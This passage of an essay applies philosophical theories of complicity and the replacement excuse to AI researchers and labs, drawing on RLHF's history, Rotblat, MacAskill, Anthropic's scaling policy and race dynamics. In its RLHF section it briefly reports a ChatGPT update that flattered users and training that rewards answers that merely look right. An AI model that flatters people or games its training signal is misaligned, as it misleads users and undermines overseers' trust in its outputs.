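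Kutz extends his account to harms with no common plan, such as pollution from millions of cars. Drivers don't intend to pollute together, but they share a way of life that produces the pollution, and he thinks they should see themselves as participants in it in a weaker sense. Lawson (2013) proposes a simpler extension: people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. That standard would include many AI researchers. But if participation no longer requires a shared aim, we need another way to tell who is participating, and causal contribution is the obvious candidate.

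It may be better to treat involvement as a matter of degree. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan identify three things that make a group member to blame for more of what the others contribute: shared intentions, influence on one another, and common knowledge. Rival AI companies share few intentions, but they influence one another a great deal, since each one's releases put pressure on the others. They also know a lot about what the others are doing. A researcher might therefore be to blame for a little of what other companies do, especially where her own lab's haste makes them hurry.

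Whether someone is complicit may also depend on what the other members of the group know. *Being implicated* describes a large group of people who pour paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam knows that the solvent is toxic and pours in a little too. The others have already poured in enough to kill the fish many times over. It seems right to be indignant with Adam for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish. The article suggests that he would be implicated in their death if the others had also been culpable.

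Applied to AI, this would mean that a worried researcher is responsible only for her own recklessness if her thousands of colleagues are reasonably unworried. If most of them are worried too and say nothing, she may be implicated in what they do together. The survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so she can hardly assume that all her colleagues are innocent.

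### When everyone has to answer

These accounts seem to need someone to blame, but AI might do harm even if everyone took reasonable care. Many philosophers worry that nobody would then be responsible, because nobody could control or predict what the system did. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem with AI harms is instead an abundance of responsible people.

By responsibility he means answerability, which is having to explain and justify one's conduct to those affected. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

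1. The person caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents may ask the driver to account for what happened, and that the driver would wrong them by calling it bad luck and walking away. "I did my best, but I failed" might be a sufficient answer.

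He then replaces the driver with a self-driving vehicle that crashes because of the combined effects of its software, tyres, sensors and warning systems. Everyone who contributed is answerable, however small their part. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people contribute, so two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. A smaller contribution may only weaken a person's duty to answer, or mean that investigators should start with somebody else.

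This limits the replacement excuse. Someone who stood ready to cause a harm but never acted doesn't meet the first condition, and can truthfully say that he didn't do it. The person who acted can't say that, and she still has to answer for what she did, though she may mention her replacement when she answers.

Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because there may be too many contributors to hold them all answerable in practice, but choosing a few would be arbitrary and unjust. A fraud victim who received a short explanation from each of the thousands of people behind a large model would be little better off. He suggests that people in suitable positions could take responsibility voluntarily, which would let others hold them answerable without singling them out unfairly. The people with most to answer for may be the least likely to volunteer, so companies might need to assign this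 responsibility before anything goes wrong, much as Thompson recommends.

Kiener's second condition also needs a limit. He assumes that everyone involved in developing AI has a general duty to guard against its usual risks, but he doesn't settle how far back development begins. An engineer who tests a vehicle's brakes clearly has a duty to guard against crashes, but it would be strange to say that the mathematician Günther Schulz, whose 1933 approximation now helps to train language models, had a duty to guard against their risks.

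### Four researchers and one reckless release

Suppose a frontier lab releases a model although its own tests show that it will help criminals break into hospital computers, and criminals then use it for that. The main wrong is the lab's decision to release. Four people contributed to the model:

- a student who published a faster optimizer, which the lab used
- an academic who built a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do
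- an engineer who trained the model and wanted it released early
- a safety researcher who opposed the release, but whose method made the model pleasant enough to sell

The table applies Lepora and Goodin's formula to each of them. The inputs are invented. Responsibility, contribution and shared purpose are each scored from 0 to 1.

| Person | RF | CF | SP | Blame if BF is 10 | Blame if BF is 100 |
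|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Academic | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 18 |

With the less serious harm, the engineer and the safety researcher are equally to blame. With the more serious one, the safety researcher is almost twice as much to blame as the engineer, although she opposed the release and the engineer wanted it. This happens because the formula multiplies a person's contribution by the badness of the wrong, but not her shared purpose, so her purpose matters relatively less as the wrong gets worse. When Lepora and Goodin state their view in words, they say only that blame is a function of the four factors, so they could accept a different formula. If we multiplied shared purpose by badness as well, the engineer's blame would rise to 9.9 for the less serious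 harm and 99 for the more serious one, and the safety researcher's would stay the same.

**The student** has the best case for escaping blame. On Kutz's account, she shares a project with others who try to make training faster, but not with the managers who ignored the lab's tests. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether she should have known that her optimizer would contribute to a wrong. She could have guessed that large labs would use it, as some used Muon, but she could hardly have guessed that one of them would ignore its own tests. Gardner would count her as a contributor because the lab used her method. If it had tried the optimizer and gone back to its old one, she would have contributed nothing. She may also have no duty to guard against attacks on hospitals, since the only precaution she could have taken seems to be not publishing.

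**The academic** is harder to judge because a benchmark gives companies a target to train towards but can also reveal a dangerous skill before release. If her benchmark produced the warning that the lab ignored, it would be perverse to call her an accomplice. If it rewarded skill at breaking into computers and the lab trained its model to score well on it, she did contribute.

What she knew about the benchmark's use matters too. In late 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians, and had access to much of it. Some of the mathematicians said they had not known. Someone in their position could deny that she intended to do her part for OpenAI and, in reply to Lepora and Goodin, that she knew what she was contributing to. Mathematicians approached by benchmark companies in the future can ask who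 is funding the work before they contribute.

Academics can also encourage a company without giving it anything it needs. *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock, 2016) applies Lepora and Goodin's account to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Brock argues that by returning to the same supplier, shoppers can signal that they accept how it treats its workers, and so contribute to what it does next. A respected professor who keeps appearing at a careless lab's launches may do the same.

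**The engineer** is implicated on every account. She intended to do her part in building the model, her work helped to produce it, and she had a duty to guard against its misuse. If training the model was itself part of the wrong, Lepora and Goodin would count her as a co-principal rather than an accomplice. If only the decision to release it was wrong, her role in that decision matters. Lepora and Goodin contrast a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who is paid to do a technical job to somebody else's specification. Both are complicit, but only the first is a "plan-maker". An engineer who argued for the early release is closer to the first scientist than an engineer who learned about it from the news.

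The safety researcher helped the lab sell a model she thought it should not have released. On Kutz's account, her complicity depends on how we describe the project: she took part if it was making a helpful model, but not if it was releasing that model despite the tests. Opposing the release doesn't clear her on Lepora and Goodin's account, because she knew her method would make the model more useful and that the lab might misuse it. Gardner would ask what she was trying to achieve when she developed the method, and whether that was a good enough reason.

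### Safety research that sells the product

The fourth case resembles the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Christiano saw it as a first step towards keeping more powerful systems under human control.

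Reinforcement learning from human feedback also turned out to be commercially useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. Some people who worried about AI began to say that Christiano's safety research had helped start a commercial race.

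Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could hardly study harder problems of control before they had tried the simple solution. He thought RLHF had mattered little to companies' profits so far, because training a model to imitate good human answers works nearly as well. He added that as the method became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He also argued that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI's abilities for longer, which might have made later progress more sudden.

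His point about imitation is important because OpenAI's small model had learned from human-written answers before it learned from comparisons, so some of its advantage over GPT-3 would have remained without RLHF. But ChatGPT brought a great deal of money and competition into AI, and even if RLHF was responsible for only a modest share of that effect, its contribution could be large. Nobody can measure that share, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2022 with a chatbot trained only by imitation.

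Later assessments of the safety benefits have been mixed. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the method in 2023 and found that many of its problems had no complete solution. For example, people can fail to notice a model's mistakes, so training may reward answers that merely look right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter users, and said that a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so a lab could report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model.

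None of this shows that Christiano was wrong to do the research. Lepora and Goodin insist that complicity can be right on balance. Their main example is the aid agencies that fed and treated Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps where the militias behind the genocide were using civilians as human shields. The agencies knew the militias would steal supplies and gain power from the aid. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies were complicit in this but still justified in giving medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. A safety researcher could defend her work the same way if her method prevented more harm than it caused by helping the lab sell its models.

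Christiano's main argument also meets Gardner's condition. By his own account, he worked on RLHF because he thought it would help researchers make AI safer, so his defence relies on the reason he had for doing the work. His claim that others would have developed the method anyway is a weaker defence. If others would have developed RLHF just as soon, any harm he caused by speeding up AI is smaller, but they would also have produced most of its safety benefits. To claim credit for those benefits, he has to argue that safety researchers gained something by starting early, such as practice with the method before companies depended on it.

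## Taking the job before someone worse does

Christiano's weaker defence was that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Some people in AI go further and say that whoever took their place would have done more harm. This claim needs more evidence, because it depends on how a substitute would have behaved as well as on whether there would have been one.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, puts the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue even if George refuses, and that the post will then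 go to someone who would pursue it with greater zeal, which is partly why he wants George to take it.

A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, so must tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that utilitarians also reach it in the wrong way. George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment that is part of who he is. The utilitarian asks him to treat it as one preference among many, and to set it aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice produces the most well-being. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning roughly the unity of a person's convictions and actions. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

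Consequentialists reply that the people the weapons might kill have far more at stake than George. If the keener man developed a gas that killed a thousand people, it would be hard to defend George's refusal to their families by saying that he had been true to himself. Williams took this objection seriously. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but will free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious.

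Jim knows exactly whom he would save, but George has to guess how a stranger would work over many years. George would protect people only if he did the job less well than the stranger. If he does it much worse, the laboratory may dismiss him and hire the keener stranger after all.

The argument therefore needs four conditions:

1. Someone else really would take the post and would do more harm in it.
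2. The person who takes it uses whatever influence it brings to reduce the harm.
3. There is a point at which that person would leave, and they would recognise it.
4. Their taking part does not speed up a wider race by enough to cancel the benefit.

Williams stipulates that the first condition holds. To see how much depends on this, suppose the keener man's research would do 100 units of harm and George's would do 40. The table shows the expected harm under three assumptions.

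| Assumption | George refuses | George accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The keener man takes the post, or else leaves the field | 100 | 40 |
| The keener man takes the post, or else has a 50% chance of similar work elsewhere | 100 | 90 |
| If George refuses, there is only a 30% chance that anyone fills the post | 30 | 40 |

In the second case, George mostly moves his rival to another laboratory. In the third, he does harm by accepting, even though he is much less dangerous than the only other candidate.

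### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, with the British team at Los Alamos. He feared that Germany would build one first, and hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. The older chemist made the same argument, but about the keener man rather than a country.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. By the end of 1944 it was clear the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*,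 he was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He said these scientists were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

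Nobody on his list said that someone else would have done the work. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or people may use the replacement excuse mainly when they have to defend themselves later. Few of them could have pointed to a worse rival by then. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few people there questioned whether to continue.

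Rotblat is the clearest example of the third condition. He had joined for a reason that could be proved false, and he left when it was. His colleagues knew the same facts, but by then they had other reasons to stay. Similarly, a researcher who joins a frontier lab to keep ahead of a reckless rival may stay after the rival drops out because she has a mortgage and wants to finish an interesting problem.

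The project did badly on the fourth condition. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist in the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely copied an American design. The effort to build the bomb before one dangerous government did helped another get it sooner. Some physicists had worried about a post-war arms race while they were still building the first bombs.

Rotblat's departure probably achieved very little at the time. The first test took place less than seven months after he sailed. He could not set an example by leaving, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who had a file wrongly accusing him of spying, forbade him to discuss his reasons. His colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had far more influence afterwards, through the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both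 sides of the Cold War, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Someone deciding whether to stay in a bad job for the sake of influence should compare that influence with what they could do outside. But some of Rotblat's authority came from having been at Los Alamos, so his example also supports spending some time inside.

### Oil companies, Engels and Schindler

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned this reasoning into career advice. His example is Sophie, a graduate who wants to do as much good as she can. If she saves ten lives a week at a charity where her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. If she instead takes a lucrative job and gives away most of her salary, almost the whole donation counts as her difference, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have kept the money.

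MacAskill then applied the argument to jobs that many people think are harmful. If Sophie turns down a post as an engineer at an oil company, somebody else will take it, probably somebody who cares less about the climate. So she makes nobody worse off by taking the job, and her donations help some people. MacAskill argues that the people most threatened by climate change would ask her to accept if they were well enough informed.

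Taking other jobs changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different poor people from those her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill thinks it is still permissible for her to take the job if she doesn't intend the harm and either causes less of it than her replacement would or does much more good with her donations. He rules out "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

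MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but thinks most graduates are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against working for an oil company or a bank, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a campaigner who hates oil companies because they warm the planet should want to work for one if that would reduce warming. He also cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working in his family's textile firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and who seems to have shown great integrity in doing so.

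This reply works for people who are committed to an outcome. George may instead be committed to taking no part in making such weapons, and that commitment is not a mistake that better information could correct. Similarly, a researcher who wants the world to survive AI can weigh one lab against another, but one who thinks that nobody should take part in building a machine that might kill everyone has already ruled out working on it at any lab.

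MacAskill's strongest example is Oskar Schindler, a German businessman whose factories made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis. Schindler used the money he made to save about 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. MacAskill says that anyone who condemns harmful jobs in general has to explain why we admire Schindler.

Schindler meets the conditions better than almost anybody. Another owner would have worked the prisoners to death and produced more shells. Schindler constantly used his position to protect them, at great risk to himself, and spent his fortune on bribes. But he went to Kraków and took over his first factory to make money, not to keep out someone worse. The rescue came later, so his example is better evidence for using a bad position well than for seeking one.

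We also remember Schindler because he was so unusual. Falk and colleagues cite interviews with doctors who had chosen which prisoners at Auschwitz would die immediately. Many of them justified this by saying that the "horrible machinery would go on" whether or not they took part. Schindler's position looked similar from a distance, since he also worked for the regime and could have been replaced. He differed from the doctors in how he used his position, which nobody could have checked when he accepted it.

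A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, points out that people can also be tempted to feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money while sharing responsibility for the harm with colleagues, so the harm feels lighter. The post quotes a man named Allen, who says he worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He thought everyone in the business of bundling mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage.

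### Second thoughts about replaceability

MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The organisation used his argument in its early years and later apologised. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view and had used that view "as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs".

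80,000 Hours concluded that replaceability reduces a person's effect by an unknown amount, because employers often fail to fill skilled jobs and the unsuccessful candidate goes to work somewhere else, as George's rival might. It added that harmful work can damage a person's character and encourage others to do the same.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours published a longer analysis, co-written by MacAskill, who had become more cautious by then. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers, among other cases, a person who joins a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology in order to blow the whistle if necessary. It concludes that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater.

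In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) say that some roles at these companies may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while others may be extremely harmful. They suggest avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform the world, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely.

They also point out that a company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do the work best. If the work is harmful, that is a reason to refuse, because the next candidate would probably do less of it. "Worse" can mean less scrupulous or less able, and a less able person may be safer in the post.

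"Someone worse" can mean someone less skilled or someone less concerned about AI's dangers, and which matters more depends on the job. Suppose a lab is choosing between a brilliant candidate who worries about AI and a mediocre one who doesn't. If the job is to make training runs faster, and neither would have any say over what the lab builds, the world is safer with the mediocre candidate. The brilliant one is the safer choice for protecting the lab's models from thieves. The argument about someone worse is therefore strongest where doing the job well itself reduces the danger, and weakest for capabilities research.

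People who do want influence may struggle to use it. 80,000 Hours and Koehler say that trying to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Some of its safety-focused staff resigned that spring anyway. Others may stay longer than they think they should, because pay is high and often rewards staying.

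### Arms for Saudi Arabia

Governments use the argument too. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of allegations that its forces were using British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries". Falk and colleagues quote him and note that he also expected those countries to have fewer scruples and less respect for humanitarian law. They add that such claims of a benefit may often be mere excuses.

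Johnson's first claim was doubtful. The Saudi air force relied on British-built jets, and no other country could quickly have supplied the parts and technicians to keep them flying. Germany's halt to arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018 held up a British sale of Typhoon jets, which contain German components. So one supplier's refusal had an effect, and at least one Western country was not eager to take Britain's place.

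The claim about scruples held up less well. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing the sales, because they had not reached a view on whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law in the past. The argument that Britain deserved the business because it checked more carefully than its rivals depended on its having done those checks. Johnson also didn't say what would make Britain stop selling. Without such a limit, a seller can use the same argument to keep selling whatever the customer does, as long as it can point to a less scrupulous rival.

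### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, justifies its existence in a similar way. It thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but it is making what it calls a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. The bet combines the inevitability claim with the claim that Anthropic will behave better than whoever would have taken its place.

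Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

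Making a pause depend on a lead makes some sense. A company two months ahead can delay the most advanced AI by at most two months before its rival reaches the same point, and a company with no lead delays only itself. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than maintaining one that the company would break under pressure.

But the rule removes the commitment in a close race, where haste is most dangerous. If two companies follow it and neither is ahead, neither has to stop, even if each would gladly do so if the other did. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause when it chooses, as it did with some of its training later in 2026. But an employee who joined because of the pledge can no longer tell from the policy when Anthropic will pause.

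The company has a better record on influence. According to 80,000 Hours and Koehler, its first scaling policy, in 2023, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. That is a benefit that a company without frontier models might not have achieved. However, rivals can also copy the exceptions a company makes to its promises.

Whether Anthropic speeds up the race is the hardest of the four questions. If a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, as assumed earlier, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by six months has to lower the risk by more than half a point in other ways to reduce it overall. Anthropic's safety research might do that. Nobody can measure how much the company speeds up AI or how much its research lowers the risk, and the people who have studied these effects most closely often work for the company.

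### "Someone else will develop it anyways"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, much of it writing about how AI might destroy humanity. In November 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a more candid version of the argument than any company has.

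He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He says nobody in a wiser world would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and he doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead", but warns that there are bad versions of this argument, such as one that adds "I want to be part of the action".

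Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He adds that its employees would then be doing something else. That matters a lot, since some might be working for governments or independent safety groups, and others might be helping a rival move faster.

He also considers whether a company should act as it wants every company to act, and drop out. He replies that some competitors would keep going whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not make them hold back. This is the first condition again, and it may well be true of some rivals. It is less clearly true of all of them, and a race with one reckless company might be slower than a race with five that each cite the others as a reason to continue.

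Carlsmith thinks he is especially well placed to do his own job, designing Claude's character, but he doesn't say that a worse philosopher would otherwise have done it. The work is meant to make models behave well, so his skill should reduce the harm, unlike that of an engineer who speeds up training. He admits that much of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not fix that. A more pleasant model may also sell better, as happened with RLHF.

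One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, except that it concludes the opposite. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. A reader quoted a sharper objection, written by an AI system, that Carlsmith had not explored how rationalisation might lead many safety-minded researchers to converge on the same justification for joining labs that they think could end the world.

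Agreement among researchers proves little by itself, because thoughtful people also converge on good arguments. Its value as evidence depends on how likely they would be to reach this conclusion if it were false. Suppose a worried researcher with an attractive offer would accept 90% of the time if accepting were right, and 60% of the time if it were wrong. Someone who began at 50% and learned that she had accepted should be only 60% confident that she is right. A second researcher's acceptance would be weaker evidence if she had read the first one's essay and received a similar offer.

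The people who join the labs also tend to be those the argument convinces, so a new employee will find that almost all her colleagues accept it. Carlsmith recognises that a company can distort its employees' views and that owning shares can bias them. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree, and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. He also agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself.

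He is less definite about when he would leave. He says he would go if he could no longer write as he wants, or if he concluded that joining was a mistake, but that he would most likely leave for better work elsewhere. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. A commenter asked what conditions would make that a good idea, but the essay doesn't list any.

Rotblat needed to know only whether Germany was building a bomb, and by the end of 1944 he had an answer. Carlsmith's question, whether a company does more good than harm in a fast-changing race, may never have so clear an answer. That makes it more important for an employee to decide in advance what would be a sign that she should leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests, or its managers repeatedly overruling the safety staff. Before her first day, she could give a list of these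 signs to a friend outside the industry and ask the friend to read it back to her once a year.

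## Inevitability and what researchers can do together

Anthropic's bet and Carlsmith's reasons for joining the company both assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company decides. People who say this may be making any of three predictions:

- some day: people will eventually build AI that surpasses them at almost everything
- by this date: they will have built it by 2030, for example
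- in this form: a few companies will build it in a race, before anyone knows how to control it

An argument for the first prediction may not support the other two. California will almost certainly have another large earthquake, but we can't infer from that whether it will come before 2030 or which buildings will fall.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the first prediction carefully and in general terms. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

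Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science carried on. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case. The ban would not count as making research "cease", because Bostrom's condition is about science and technology as a whole.

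The conjecture also has no deadline. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody develops a technology, and that a group of researchers could halve this chance by refusing to work on it. Their refusal would reduce the chance that the technology exists within ten years from 40% to 22%, but after 200 years the chance is above 99% either way. The researchers could therefore substantially delay a technology even if it was always going to be developed. So a researcher who cites the conjecture hasn't shown that her own work makes no difference to the next ten years.

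Showing that a technology is inevitable does little to show what form it will take. Bostrom allows that the results may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, and on the laws and customs in place when those technologies arrive. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he was arguing that companies must slow down. The two statements are consistent if he meant in January only that the transition would happen eventually. But a reader who thought he meant the timing was inevitable too would have seen no point in his later proposal to slow down.

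### How believing in a race can start one

In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two men and several others founded OpenAI. Six years later, some of its former employees founded Anthropic on a similar argument. Both groups believed that AI was coming anyway, and their decisions added two more companies competing to build it.

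A simple example shows how such a belief can be self-fulfilling. Two labs each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first lab, and the second lab's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Second lab holds back | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab holds back | 10 | 0 |
| First lab races | 7 | 4 |

Both labs do best if both hold back. Let p be the first lab's estimate of the chance that the second will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is worth more only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If each lab puts the chance at 50%, both will race, and each will conclude that it was right to distrust the other.

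Good information about each other's positions could help these two labs. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees applied this idea in an open letter they signed in 2026, after Anthropic had refused the US Department of War's terms for military AI. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and wrote: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

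If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, information would not be enough, because each lab would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do. Both would still prefer holding back together to racing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a name that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. To hold back, the labs would need an agreement with inspections and penalties. Whether they face this situation or the earlier one depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everybody, including the winner, has little to gain from racing alone, while one who mainly expects to win customers has a lot to gain.

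### Technologies that people have held back

Human reproductive cloning is the best-known case of lasting restraint. Researchers in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. The technical obstacles have shrunk, and researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. But restraint has been easier with human cloning because few people want to clone themselves, no army or company would gain much from it, and early attempts would probably produce many miscarriages and sick children.

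Restraint has been less successful in editing the genes of human embryos. Many scientists had agreed that it was too early to create edited babies, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. It took only one researcher to break the norm, but his announcement didn't set off a rush of similar attempts.

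Scientists have also managed to pause research. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until scientists worked out safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. The biologists were few enough to know one another, and they had to wait only months.

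The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is the worst failure. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes anthrax for a weapon can look much like one that makes vaccines.

AI resembles the failures in one important respect, because companies and armies want it very badly, but it is easier to detect than anthrax. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and come from a handful of manufacturers. That advantage shrinks with time. If methods become about 2.1 times more efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in a little over nine years. Inspectors could find a data centre with 100,000 chips from a satellite photograph, but not one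 with 100. Limits on chips can therefore delay a dangerous system for years, but probably can't prevent it for ever.

### Someone else, one level up

If all researchers refuse together, nobody is left to replace them, just as nobody is left to drive the buses when all the drivers strike at once. A group can therefore use the excuse that "someone else would do it" only if someone outside the group would.

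In AI, someone else usually would do the work. If every engineer at one lab refused to train the next model, a rival would train something similar. If every American company stopped, the government would point to China. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). An engineer makes the same excuse by saying that the next applicant would do the job anyway.

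The excuse that someone else would build a system no longer applies once every country that could build it has agreed not to. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, has proposed such an agreement. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), she wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people will stay in control of them.

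A smaller group can still gain time. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the leading companies alone stopped, his institute might need six months to catch up, and perhaps longer, because it would have nobody to follow. The leaders couldn't prevent the technology from arriving, but they might delay it by six months, half the year of preparation that was so valuable in earlier examples.

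### Acting well alone and badly together

Donald Regan showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that, even if we judge acts by their results, it is not enough for each person to do whatever is best given what the others do. In his example, two people each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one does.

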